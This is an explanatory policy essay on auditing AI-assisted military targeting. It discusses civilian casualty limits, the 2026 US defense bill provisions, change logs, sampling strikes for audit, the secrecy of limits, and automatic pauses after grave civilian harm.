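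If software filters targets by estimated civilian casualties, the casualty limit is part of its selection logic, and a complete record should include it. But if an officer looks up the limit in a paper order and calls a superior, the software has no limit to record. A command could avoid the requirement by keeping its limit out of the system.

The Senate text would also create a central record of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would help identify software that misreads images. But if an officer expected a strike to kill 18 civilians, the limit was 20, and the strike killed 18, the record would probably leave it out because the software had worked as intended.

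The House passed its own version of the defense bill by 216 votes to 212, according to *House passes $1.15 trillion defense bill in near party-line vote* (Stassis, 22 July 2026). Section 1524 would make the Pentagon update its directive on autonomous weapons to cover AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, which clearly includes decision-support systems such as Maven. The updated policy would have to address auditability and traceability, but the Pentagon would decide what those require. On 5 June, President Trump had already ordered a rewrite of the same directive.

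Neither version was law by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The two chambers usually agree on a joint text and vote on it in December or January, so negotiators could still drop or weaken any of these sections.

A more serious gap, according to Just Security, is that none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm before forces use an AI system, or a review after a strike in which AI contributed to civilian deaths. The bills also do not address the pace of strikes. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,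 critics warn*). A law that requires human approval would not, by itself, give the officer more time to check an estimate.

Testing may also be harder to pay for. The Senate text gives much of it to the Pentagon's operational testing office, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

International rules will take longer. The Science Diplomat reported that governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed in November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, but left open whether the rules would be binding. These weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention, so rules limited to them would not cover a system that recommends a house as a target and waits for an officer to approve the strike, whatever casualty limit the officer applies.

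### Change logs and independent tests

A log of every change to a limit would take fewer resources than the other proposals. Reporters needed more than a year and over 100 interviews to reconstruct the Israeli orders of 2023 and 2024, while a log would have shown the dates immediately. It would have to cover limits set in written orders as well as in software, and somebody outside the operation should hold a copy that commanders cannot edit. The log would record who chose the limit of 20 and how long it lasted, but not whether that limit was reasonable.

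Testing the estimates is harder. Even if the Pentagon agreed to let auditors check a sample of strikes, the sample would have to be large enough to find rare disasters. Suppose 2 per cent of strikes kill far more people than expected. A random sample of 50 strikes would miss all of them with a probability of

0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.36

or 36 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, auditors would need to check 149 strikes. That is about 1 per cent of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. They could do better by checking more strikes in crowded districts and more with estimates close to the limit.

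The Hatra case shows why auditors should not rely only on the military's video. The footage was not enough to determine whether four people or 11 had died, and the case began with a letter from a car owner. A useful test would also need hospital records, interviews with survivors and reports from groups such as Airwars.

### Would publishing a limit help the enemy?

Militaries object to disclosing the limit mainly because an enemy who knows it also knows how many civilians to shelter behind. The former official who criticised announcing a limit of zero told BuzzFeed News that fighters would then never travel "without a woman in the front seat and a child in the back".

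This is a good reason to keep a current limit secret, but how good depends on how superiors treat requests to exceed it. If they approve nearly every request, as Lloyd Austin reportedly did, a fighter who brings one more civilian into the house gains a delay at most. If they usually refuse, the fighter may be safe, and civilians are in more danger of being used as shields.

Keeping the limits secret also protects less than it seems to, because an enemy can watch which targets the other side leaves alone. BuzzFeed News cited reports that Islamic State fighters were moving into civilian homes to avoid American airstrikes. The fighters didn't need to know the exact limit to see that this might help.

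The objection is much weaker for old limits. A government could publish each limit a year or two after replacing it, unless forces still use the same number elsewhere. Something like this happened by accident with Hatra. When Central Command released the file in November 2015, officials had reportedly been loosening the limit of zero for some weeks.

The objection also does not apply to inspectors or members of Congress who can read secret documents, because they could see current limits without telling the enemy anything. The greater difficulty is getting the Pentagon to answer their questions. Just Security's *The Dangers of Hegseth’s “Warfighter” Ethos* (2026) reports that 46 senators and 121 members of Congress demanded answers about the Minab strike and received no meaningful response.

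### Pausing after grave harm

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should automatically suspend use of the targeting system involved for similar missions. An independent review and a public explanation would follow. The idea comes from software engineering, where a team may stop releasing new features once a service has failed too often. The Red Cross has made a milder recommendation, that militaries retest or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability or legality.

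A pause would stop a command from repeating an error while investigators look for its cause. How much it would disrupt operations depends on which missions count as similar. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so suspending it for every planned strike after Minab would have halted or slowed most of the campaign. Suspending only strikes that relied on the same old database entries would have disrupted the campaign far less and addressed the reported fault more directly.

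A pause could also come too late. The air operations centre found the report from Hatra credible on 23 April 2015, 41 days after the strike. The American and Israeli campaign in Iran hit 17,000 targets in 40 days, according to Airwars figures that Just Security cites. At the speed of the Hatra inquiry, a pause would have begun after the last of those strikes. A stop rule would therefore need to start a pause on weaker evidence, such as a plausible report of ten or more unexpected deaths, and lift it quickly if the report proved false.

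A command could also lower the casualty limit instead of switching off the software. If a strike killed many more people than expected, a more senior officer could decide on every strike in the same district that relied on the same kind of estimate until somebody had checked the method. Forces could still attack urgent targets. But any such rule would penalize a command for discovering civilian deaths, so the people who count the dead should not work for the commander whose strikes it would restrict.
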